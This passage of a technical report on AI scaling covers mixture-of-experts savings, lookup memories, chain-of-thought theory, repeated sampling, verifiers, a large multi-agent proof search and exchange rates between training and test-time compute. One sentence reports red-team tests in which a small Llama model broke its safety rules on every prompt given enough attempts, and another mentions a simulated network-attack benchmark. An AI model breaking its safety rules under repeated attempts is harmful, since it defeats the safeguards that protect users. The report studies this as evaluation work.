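In an influential 2022 study, Aidan Clark and colleagues at DeepMind found the opposite: the advantage of MoE models shrank with size and would disappear beyond a certain scale. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the experiment's design, which trained every model on the same amount of text. MoE models need more tokens than dense ones at the same compute budget, so the larger MoE models were probably undertrained. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the advantage of MoE models keeps growing only if the supply of text grows too.

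Theory gives some support to the idea of a constant. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived an upper bound on an MoE model's error of the form

error ≲ N_act^(−2β/d) + N_act/n + R/n

where N_act is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, β the smoothness of the function to learn and d the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. R counts the possible routing choices and grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. The exponents are the same as for a dense model with N_act parameters, so extra experts mostly change the constants. But this is a worst-case bound for a simplified class of models. It guarantees that the error is no larger than a certain amount, and it leaves open whether real routers, which learn useful patterns, do better.

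Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined the same question for a decade of other improvements. An earlier study had estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than a hundredfold of that. They could explain much of the rest only by allowing some gains to grow with compute. The largest of these gains came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, with Transformers. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one, because its loss curve was steeper, with an exponent of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067.

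Extending these curves to 2023 budgets gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move to Transformers and the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter can lower the total to 485-fold or raise it to about 36,000-fold. The estimate is also based on models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues did not test MoE, which is hard to train well at the small sizes they used. They assumed a fixed twofold gain, taken from earlier papers. Their finding that progress in MoE models is zero when measured against dense Transformers follows directly from that assumption, so it isn't evidence that the saving stays constant. Their work does show that a small-scale test can badly underestimate an improvement whose value grows with compute. On present evidence, such a test would probably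 underestimate MoE's gain too, but only mildly.

### Does it save data?

Besides leverage, Tian and colleagues at Ant Group fitted formulas for the best number of training tokens at each compute budget, separately for dense models and for an MoE design with 7.8% of its experts active. By these formulas, the best dense model at 10^20 FLOP trains on 22 billion tokens and the best MoE model on 34 billion. At 10^22 FLOP, the figures are 180 billion and 323 billion. The MoE model therefore needs considerably more text at equal compute.

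The MoE model also reaches a lower loss, so a fairer comparison is with an equally good dense model. The leverage of this MoE design at 10^20 FLOP is about 2.5, so the dense model needs 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP to match it. At that budget the best dense model trains on 33 billion tokens, almost the same number as the MoE model. At 10^22 FLOP, the same calculation gives 324 billion tokens for the dense model and 323 billion for the MoE model. Sparsity cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 2.5 to 3.6 but leaves the amount of text almost unchanged. The test with Ling-mini-beta supports this, since the two models reached nearly the same loss on the same trillion tokens.

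Idle parameters can still help a model learn somewhat more from a fixed body of text. In the Amazon law, adding experts lowered the loss without any new tokens. Enlarging a dense model on the same text also lowers the loss but takes more compute, and neither method removes the penalty for limited data. That penalty stays at 0.270 in the table however many experts the model has, and the Tencent law also has a separate data term that the number of experts doesn't affect. If developers use the compute they save to train for longer, as the formulas recommend, they run out of text at a smaller compute budget than they would with dense models.

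These laws provide little evidence about training on repeated text. Amazon's runs, for example, used each token only once. In a 2023 experiment, Fuzhao Xue and colleagues trained models on the same text many times and found that the resulting damage depended strongly on the number of parameters and much less on FLOP per token. A sparse model has more parameters than a dense model with the same FLOP per token, so it should be more prone to memorising a small dataset. By contrast, the theoretical bound above suggests that idle experts should do little harm when data are scarce, because its main data term depends on active parameters.

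Moderate repetition may be safe, however. In 2025 Houyi Li and colleagues compared MoE and dense models with the same total parameters and training compute. The MoE models could outperform the dense ones if the share of active parameters was in the right range, but they needed more tokens to use the same compute because they used less of it on each token. Repeating the existing text was enough to supply those tokens. MoE models therefore need repetition sooner than dense models do.

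### Recall and reasoning

Two models with the same loss can still be good at different things. A mixture-of-experts model can store a fact in an expert it rarely uses, but working through a problem takes computation on every token, and inactive parameters don't contribute any. Extra experts should therefore help recall more than reasoning.

In 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues held active parameters fixed and added experts, and found that performance on memory-heavy tasks kept improving while performance on reasoning tasks levelled off. They also proved that an MoE model with experts of a certain width cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts it has, although a slightly wider dense model can solve them easily.

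Taishi Nakamura and colleagues followed this up in August 2025 by training families of MoE models with different total sizes, active sizes and numbers of selected experts. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better. Recall improved with total parameters, but reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to total parameters, so a model could have too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at answer time removed the pattern.

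Abnar and colleagues at Apple found that loss predicted scores on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge equally well at every level of sparsity. On reading comprehension, however, sparser models did worse than their loss predicted. The researchers suspected that these models do too little computation per token, and found that writing out a chain of thought helped MoE models more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. This seems to conflict with Nakamura's result, though the two groups used different models and tasks.

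The results for the two Ant Group models are also mixed. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 48.0 and Ling-mini-beta 35.7. But Ling-mini-beta scored higher on the MATH benchmark, 29.8 to 23.7, and on both reading comprehension tests. The general tendency looks real, but a leverage of seven measured by loss could be worth much less on one reasoning task and more on another.

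### Lookup memories

If much of the benefit of idle parameters is recall, storing them in full expert networks may be wasteful. A lookup memory stores learned vectors in a large table and retrieves a few for each token. Retrieval takes very little arithmetic, so the table can grow with almost no increase in FLOP. Researchers at Meta tested such memory layers in 2024, with up to 128 billion parameters in the tables. Their models beat dense models trained with more than twice the compute, as well as MoE models of equal size and compute. The gains were largest on factual questions.

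DeepSeek's Engram, published in January 2026, uses an even simpler kind of lookup. At each position, it uses a fixed rule to convert the last two or three tokens into addresses in a table. It reads the vectors stored there, and a learned gate sets how much of them to add to the model's representation. The model can then look up the meaning of a phrase such as "Bank of England", whereas an ordinary Transformer would use its early layers to assemble that meaning from separate words.

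DeepSeek's researchers tested how best to divide a fixed number of idle parameters between experts and the table. Loss was lowest with roughly 20% to 25% of them in the table. They then compared a 27-billion-parameter model that included Engram with an ordinary MoE model of the same total size and FLOP per token. The Engram model scored about three points higher on MMLU and five points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning. The larger gain on reasoning was surprising because Engram only stores information. The researchers attribute it to lookups freeing the early layers for other work, which in effect makes the network deeper.

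Engram also eases the memory problem. Its addresses depend only on the text, not on a router's choice at each layer, so the system can fetch the vectors in advance from ordinary computer memory, which is far cheaper than GPU memory. In DeepSeek's test, keeping a 100-billion-parameter table in ordinary memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

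## How does extra computation at answer time improve answers?

A mixture-of-experts model reduces the computation per token. Developers can also have an unchanged model produce more tokens for each question, which researchers call using test-time compute. At DeepSeek-V3's 74 billion FLOP per token, a ten-token answer takes 740 billion FLOP. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, the total is about a thousand times higher.

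Those extra tokens can go into one long line of reasoning or into many separate attempts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) calls computation serial (or sequential) when later steps depend on earlier ones, and parallel when the steps run independently. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A player can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others. Solving many easy puzzles may take as much total work as solving one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

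### Why writing out steps helps

A transformer produces each token in one pass through its layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, so the number of steps it can run one after another in a single pass is fixed, however long the question is.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of shuffles of five objects and trained them to work out the final arrangement. Models that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time in most settings, no better than guessing. Models that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle could solve the task with only a few layers. Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, so the researchers tested whether this explained the difference.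 They trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without reading them back, and these models still did poorly.

Writing out intermediate results helps a model because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. A result that emerges only in the last layer comes too late for the model to use in that pass. Once the model writes the result as a token, the next pass takes it in at the first layer, so every layer can build on it.

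Li and colleagues made this precise by having a transformer imitate a circuit of logic gates, one token per gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's inputs from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network computes its output. For example, if a circuit negates its first input and then combines the result with its second input in an AND gate, the model given the inputs 0 and 1 writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. In general, a transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

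The same explanation applies to a 2022 experiment in which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning. The models did no better than when they answered directly, because the dots took up tokens but stored no intermediate results.

The benefit depends on how many steps the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows which problems transformers can solve when the number of steps grows with n, the length of the input. In the table, TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a gate count that grows no faster than a power of n. P is the class that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a power of n.

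| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Adding up a list of numbers |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | Nothing new |
| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can | Tracking five shuffled objects |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Solving a system of linear equations |

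*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a slightly tighter bound for a logarithmic number of steps than Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier one. Nobody has proved that P is larger than TC0, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey of these results, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, so the gains in the table rest on a conjecture, though a widely believed one. Li and colleagues' result needs no conjecture for models that calculate with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, because such models are even weaker without written steps.

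All these theorems concern what a transformer could do with ideal parameters, which training may not find. They also assume that the input keeps growing while the model's depth stays the same, but a model with 93 layers can solve many short problems in one pass. Liu and colleagues add that a problem that is serial in general can still have many easy cases, or approximate solutions that take few steps. Writing out steps can therefore extend what a model can do, but the theorems don't show how often real questions require it.

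Adding "let's think step by step" to a question can be enough to make a model write out its steps. Another method, called budget forcing, blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. Reasoning models don't need such prompting because reinforcement learning has trained them to write long chains of thought.

### One long chain or many short ones

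Some problems need a long chain of thought, and no number of short ones can replace it. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a puzzle with two separate paths of connected points. The model gets all the connections in random order and has to identify which of two endpoints is on the same path as a given starting point.

They analysed a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. If each path has 40 connections, 39 lookups are enough to solve the puzzle every time. With 19 or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly 50%, so voting over a thousand such attempts is no better than guessing. The researchers also designed branching graphs on which even attempts longer than the shortest route are barely better than guesses, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. In experiments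 on such graphs, a small transformer and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model both had a range of lengths in which slightly shorter chains of reasoning required many more attempts.

A model must produce the tokens in a long chain of reasoning in order, so adding chips can't shorten the wait as it can for separate attempts. Later tokens also take more computation because attention has more earlier text to process. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), longer reasoning suits solutions that a model can improve step by step, while repeated sampling suits problems for which it can generate and compare varied complete answers.

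### Repeated sampling

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. This gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of being right, ten attempts include a right answer 40% of the time and 100 attempts do so 99.4% of the time. For a harder problem with a 0.1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts include a right answer only about 10% of the time, and 1,000 attempts do so 63% of the time.

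Researchers don't know p, so they generate N attempts and count the C correct ones. They calculate how often a random selection of k of the N attempts would include at least one correct answer. If two of ten attempts are right, for example, 56 of the 252 possible selections of five contain neither, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the average of pass@k over a set of problems, for up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The tiny Pythia-160M solved 0.27% of a set of MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system at the time with one attempt. But on a set of competitive programming problems, none of the Pythia models solved any in 10,000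 attempts.

For most models and tasks, coverage c roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts:

−ln c ≈ a k^(−b)

When coverage is high, −ln c is close to the share of problems still unsolved. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would halve −ln c. This resembles the scaling laws for training, but it is puzzling because the chance of failing any single problem falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law.

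In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed this pattern to the mix of easy and hard problems in a benchmark. Suppose the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. A problem with a success rate of 50% has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so nearly all the remaining failures come from much harder problems. The more problems a benchmark has with success rates close to zero, the smaller b is and the more slowly coverage rises.

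Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law only if the distribution of success rates also follows one near zero. In tests of attempts to make models break their safety rules, one small Llama model was an exception and broke them on every prompt within the allowed number of tries. It had no group of very hard prompts, and its curve fell faster than a power law, which supports their account.

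The coverage law therefore describes the benchmark as much as the model. Any model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually reach 100% coverage, but this could take an impractically large number of attempts. Within a practical budget, repeated sampling finds answers that the model already produces occasionally, so it adds no new ability by the second of the three tests.

### Picking the right answer

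Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right. Someone who doesn't know the answer still has to choose among the attempts, so a right answer among 99 wrong ones may be no use to them.

The simplest approach is majority voting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. The model writes several chains of thought, and the system takes the most common final answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Voting can work even when most attempts are wrong. If 30% reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many different values, the right answer still gets the most votes.

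But voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If, in the problem with p = 5%, one wrong answer comes up in 20% of attempts, perhaps because of a common slip, a hundred attempts will include on average five right answers and 20 copies of that wrong one. At least one attempt is right 99.4% of the time, but the right answer ties or wins the vote only about one time in a thousand. Voting is then worse than a single attempt, which is right one time in 20, and more samples make a wrong result even more likely.

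Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt MATH problems many times. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) chose the final answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. For more than half the problems, the attempts included a correct answer that neither method picked.

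A verifier avoids the problem of common mistakes because it checks each answer separately. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the expected output. Reward models and language models used as judges can assess a wider range of answers but make more errors.

A verifier's errors matter more when right answers are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. If 5% of attempts are right, it accepts about 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones out of 1,000 attempts, so about a third of the accepted answers are right. If only 0.1% are right, it accepts one right answer and about 100 wrong ones. Even automatic tests have faults. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same program. In the set of programming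 problems, 35 out of 122 had tests that rejected solutions the dataset listed as correct.

How a system picks an answer still matters a great deal for current models. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming problems to each of five inexpensive models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Answering once, the models solved 419 of the 500 cases. When each model wrote three programs and then judged which was best, the total fell to 376, partly because the judge often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Each problem came with example tests, which the judge could have run. Choosing the program that passed the most of these tests solved 453 cases, and skipping the judge saved 12% to 49% of the cost.

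In mathematics, where the models had no tests to run, judging and voting performed almost equally well. With the same sets of three answers, judging was right in 186 of 292 cases and voting in 182.

### Revision and tree search

A model can also criticise its finished answer, revise it, and repeat. This serial revision might reach solutions that independent attempts miss, because each round builds on the last, but the model tends to reuse its earlier reasoning. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods with three models on three sets of problems. In 53.8% of runs, the model got stuck within the first four rounds and kept returning to much the same answers.

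Getting stuck does harm only when the answer is wrong. By comparing runs on the same problem, the researchers estimated that at least 7.7% of the places where runs got stuck held only wrong answers, even though the model could reach a right one. Switching between different models during a run reduced the chance of getting stuck by an average of 21 percentage points. These runs also found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than an equal number of independent attempts. The gain is small, but it shows that revision can find more right answers than repeated sampling. Because the new ideas came from a second model, the result is weaker evidence that one model can do this alone.

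Revision can hurt a model's performance when it takes actions as it works. Yang and colleagues tested V4.1-Flash on everyday tasks in simulated apps, where it couldn't undo its actions. It completed 49% of tasks normally, but 34% when it reviewed its own work every two steps.

Tree search checks progress before the answer is complete. The model proposes several next steps, a scorer rates them, and the search continues from the most promising one. If that branch leads to low-rated steps, the search can return to an earlier point and try another. The scorer may be the model itself or a process reward model, which rates intermediate steps instead of final answers.

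Choosing among candidates at each step could save a lot of computation. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 0.6% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 3% of the time. If the model instead proposes five candidates for each step, and a perfect scorer picks a correct one whenever there is one, the chance of getting all ten steps right is 90%. Both approaches generate 50 steps. But a real scorer makes mistakes, and one bad choice can make all the later steps wrong.

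### From game-playing programs to o1 and R1

Game-playing programs relied on computation at decision time long before language models did. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. In 2021 Andy Jones found that playing strength in the board game Hex rose predictably with both the size of the network and the computation used for search.

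Researchers then applied the same ideas to language models one at a time. In 2021 a group at OpenAI trained a verifier to choose among a model's solutions to math problems. Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting in 2022. That year DeepMind's AlphaCode also generated up to a million programs per competition problem and filtered them with example tests.

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought in which it could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI reported that accuracy improved with both more reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with a single attempt per problem, 83% when it took the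 most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scorer chose from 1,000 attempts. Most of the improvement came from the trained long chain of thought, and parallel methods added to it.

DeepSeek published its R1 model and a description of its training in January 2025. The company's researchers had also tried tree search and process reward models, without much success, because text can continue in vastly more ways than the few dozen legal moves in a chess position, and a half-finished argument is hard to judge. They had better results from rewarding correct final answers, and the model's chains of thought grew longer as training went on. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw the same lengthening when they applied reinforcement learning to their graph puzzles. These models do much of their trying and backtracking within the written chain, whereas a game program does it through a separate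 search.

### Ten thousand agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A team of agents combines serial and parallel work, because each agent follows its own line of reasoning while the others work at the same time. Unlike independent samples, agents can also build on each other's partial results by exchanging messages.

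The largest published example is the run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents running on an unreleased model proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

OpenAI divided the agents into groups and asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one, a similar question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point. Staff periodically used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass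 them to the others.

The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The group that found it had around 10,000 agents running at once, which makes at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. The total was probably lower because OpenAI added agents along the way. Work on the problem produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million tokens per agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). No chain of dependent steps in the search can have lasted longer than 88 hours, so the rest of the agent-hours had to come from agents working in parallel.

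Without a comparison run using fewer agents or an older model, nobody can tell how much test-time compute contributed to the result. The model was much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time, and the company replaced it with a further-trained version during the run. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents. People also decided which problem to concentrate on and when to share ideas between groups.

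GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents had worked from their own intermediate results during the search, and the checker confirmed the result afterwards. Voting would have been little use on a problem like this, because a right answer may turn up only once. With a formal proof, mathematicians need to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but they don't have to read 130 billion tokens to know whether the argument holds.

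## How much training is extra thinking worth?

Researchers estimate how much extra training compute would give the same gain as a given increase in test-time compute. In most estimates, ten times as much thinking gives about the same gain as three to ten times as much training. This relationship holds only over a limited range and varies widely between tasks. Extra thinking barely helps when answering a question requires a fact the model never learned.

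### Board games and programming contests

An early measurement came from Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with tree search. On a nine-by-nine board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a network needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to the minimum of one position per move.

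Jones was surprised that extra search could replace training so easily. The suggested explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended this work by repeating the Hex experiments and fitting curves to AlphaCode's results in programming contests. The last column of the table converts each result into the increase in training compute that would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in test-time compute.

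| Task | Extra test-time compute | Training compute it replaces | Value of ten times more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 15-fold | 10-fold | 7-fold |
| Hex, weak players | 40-fold | 10-fold | 4-fold |
| Hex, near-perfect players | 13-fold | 40-fold | 28-fold |
| Programming, ten submissions | 28-fold | 10-fold | 5-fold |
| Programming, unlimited submissions | 1,000,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 5-fold |

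In programming, the number of submissions allowed hardly affects the rate at which thinking can be traded for training, but it greatly affects how far the trade can go. With unlimited submissions, any correct program counts, so more attempts keep helping. The figures in that row are shaky because they rely on a curve extended over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, more attempts eventually stopped helping.

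Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times as much test-time compute could replace about a tenfold increase in training. They excluded tasks that depend on specific facts.

### Curves of equal capability

Suppose a chart plots training compute on the vertical axis against test-time compute on the horizontal axis, both on logarithmic scales, and a curve joins all the combinations that reach the same score. The measured curves are roughly L-shaped. They slope only in the middle, becoming vertical at one end and horizontal at the other, whereas a constant exchange rate would produce a straight sloping line.

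Once the curve levels off, more thinking no longer makes up for less training. This may be because a poorly trained model almost never produces the right answer, or because the system fails to pick it out. In the programming contests with ten submissions, success levelled off as the number of attempts grew because the filter didn't always select the best programs.

On the vertical part of the curve, more training no longer makes up for less thinking. A search must examine at least one position, and a language model must produce at least one answer, but some tasks need more than this minimum however good the network is. In Hex, larger networks alone stopped improving about 500 rating points short of perfect play, and only more search could close the gap. At that gap, the weaker player wins roughly 5% of games. Language models should have the same limit on long serial problems, which a fixed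 number of layers can't solve in one pass.

### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared extra thinking with extra training at equal total compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra test-time compute on 500 MATH problems, either to revise its answers or to search with the help of a trained scorer. They compared it with a larger model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each problem once.

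The amount of extra thinking the small model can afford depends on how heavily people will use it. Training costs 6N FLOP per token and answering costs 2N, so a model M times larger multiplies both bills by M. A developer who keeps the small model and spends the difference on thinking can multiply its test-time compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model would otherwise write over its lifetime, divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14 and light use (R = 0.16), the small model can think about 258 times as much. At R = 0.79 the multiple is 63. At R = 22 it is only 16, because answering already takes up most of the compute.

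Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels according to how often the small model solved them. Extra thinking generally beat the larger model on the easier levels and when the model was used lightly. On the hardest problems it helped very little, and the larger model did better. The amount of training that extra thinking could replace therefore varied even within a single benchmark of school mathematics.

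Parts of the set-up favoured the small model. The larger model trained on the same amount of text, although by the Chinchilla law a developer should increase text and parameters together. It also got no extra thinking. The researchers used 2,048 attempts at each problem to judge its difficulty, and they left this compute out of the comparison.

### Ord's rule of thumb

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord turned the earlier estimates into a formula:

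effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of test-time compute

By this rule, 100 times more thinking is worth about 25 times more pretraining. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, or two tenfold increases. Multiplying two by 0.7 gives 1.4, and 10^1.4 is about 25. Similarly, 10 times more thinking is worth five times more pretraining, and 10,000 times more is worth about 630 times more.

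The 0.7 is a round number from the middle of a range. Ord cites Jones, and Villalobos and Atkinson, for the view that one order of magnitude of test-time compute is often worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pretraining compute. At those rates, 100 times more test-time compute is worth 10 to 100 times more pretraining compute, and 10,000 times more is worth 100 to 10,000 times more. The evidence predates reasoning models, and much of it comes from a board game.

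Ord warned that many techniques stop helping at some point. In a later version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord values ten times more thinking at 3 to 10 times more pretraining and adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The rule therefore describes the sloping part of the L, and 10,000 times more thinking may lie well beyond it. The rule also compares performance and leaves out cost, which differs because a developer pays for training once but for extra thinking on every question.

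### What reasoning models gain

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, checked the trade-off between training and thinking on newer models by collecting benchmark results for models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens, while a group with ten times as much training compute needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, so ten times as much thinking is worth about seven times as much training. Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which doesn't match these token counts. Both figures fall within Ord's range.

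This comparison is rough because it averages top-scoring models from different developers and dates. It also counts tokens instead of FLOP, and a smaller model uses fewer FLOP per token.

A cleaner test in the same work compares gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a set of difficult scientific programming problems, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more per token. So weak models often can't make good use of extra thinking on hard problems, much as Snell and colleagues found.

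Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models released in every half-year, though on most benchmarks that number grew over time. So if the model is held fixed, the gains from extra thinking eventually stop, even if developers spend more on it. In this respect, extra thinking resembles enlarging a model without adding training text.

The most careful recent measurements cover only test-time compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave each model far more tokens than usual, replaced older working with summaries when it ran long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right. The table shows the average gain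 compared with the largest budget that evaluators normally use. The last column gives this gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
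| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the tested budget was less than 1.5 times the usual one, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and gains varied a lot between models.

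Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they weren't. Models rarely get such reliable feedback outside a test. The researchers also counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, so these gains partly reflect better coverage.

Another test, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, shows both ways a curve can flatten. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models tested, stopped improving at a low level. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps. The curves have similar shapes, but only the first indicates a model that needs more training before extra thinking can help. On most of the other benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, so tests with small budgets can understate the progress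 between generations.

### Training a model that will get many attempts

The Chinchilla law doesn't account for how developers will use a model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) worked out which model to train if it will make many attempts at each question and only one needs to be right. They call their results Train-to-Test (T²) scaling laws.

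Training costs 6ND, as before, and making k attempts costs 2Nk for each token of the answer. A test-time budget of C_test therefore allows k = C_test/2N attempts, so a model half the size gets twice as many. The researchers add a term for k to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a task, instead of the pretraining loss. Minimising it with both budgets fixed gives the condition

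αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ

Without the last term, this is the Chinchilla condition from the first section. The last term represents the attempts a developer gives up by making the model larger, and it moves the optimum towards a smaller model trained on more text.

A second version of the law predicts pass@k directly. Roberts and colleagues model the whole spread of success rates across questions, because the average alone gives the wrong answer. For example, if half the questions have a success rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is 10%. If every question had that average rate, ten attempts would solve 65% of them, but the true figure is 45%. The second version recommends even more overtraining than the first.

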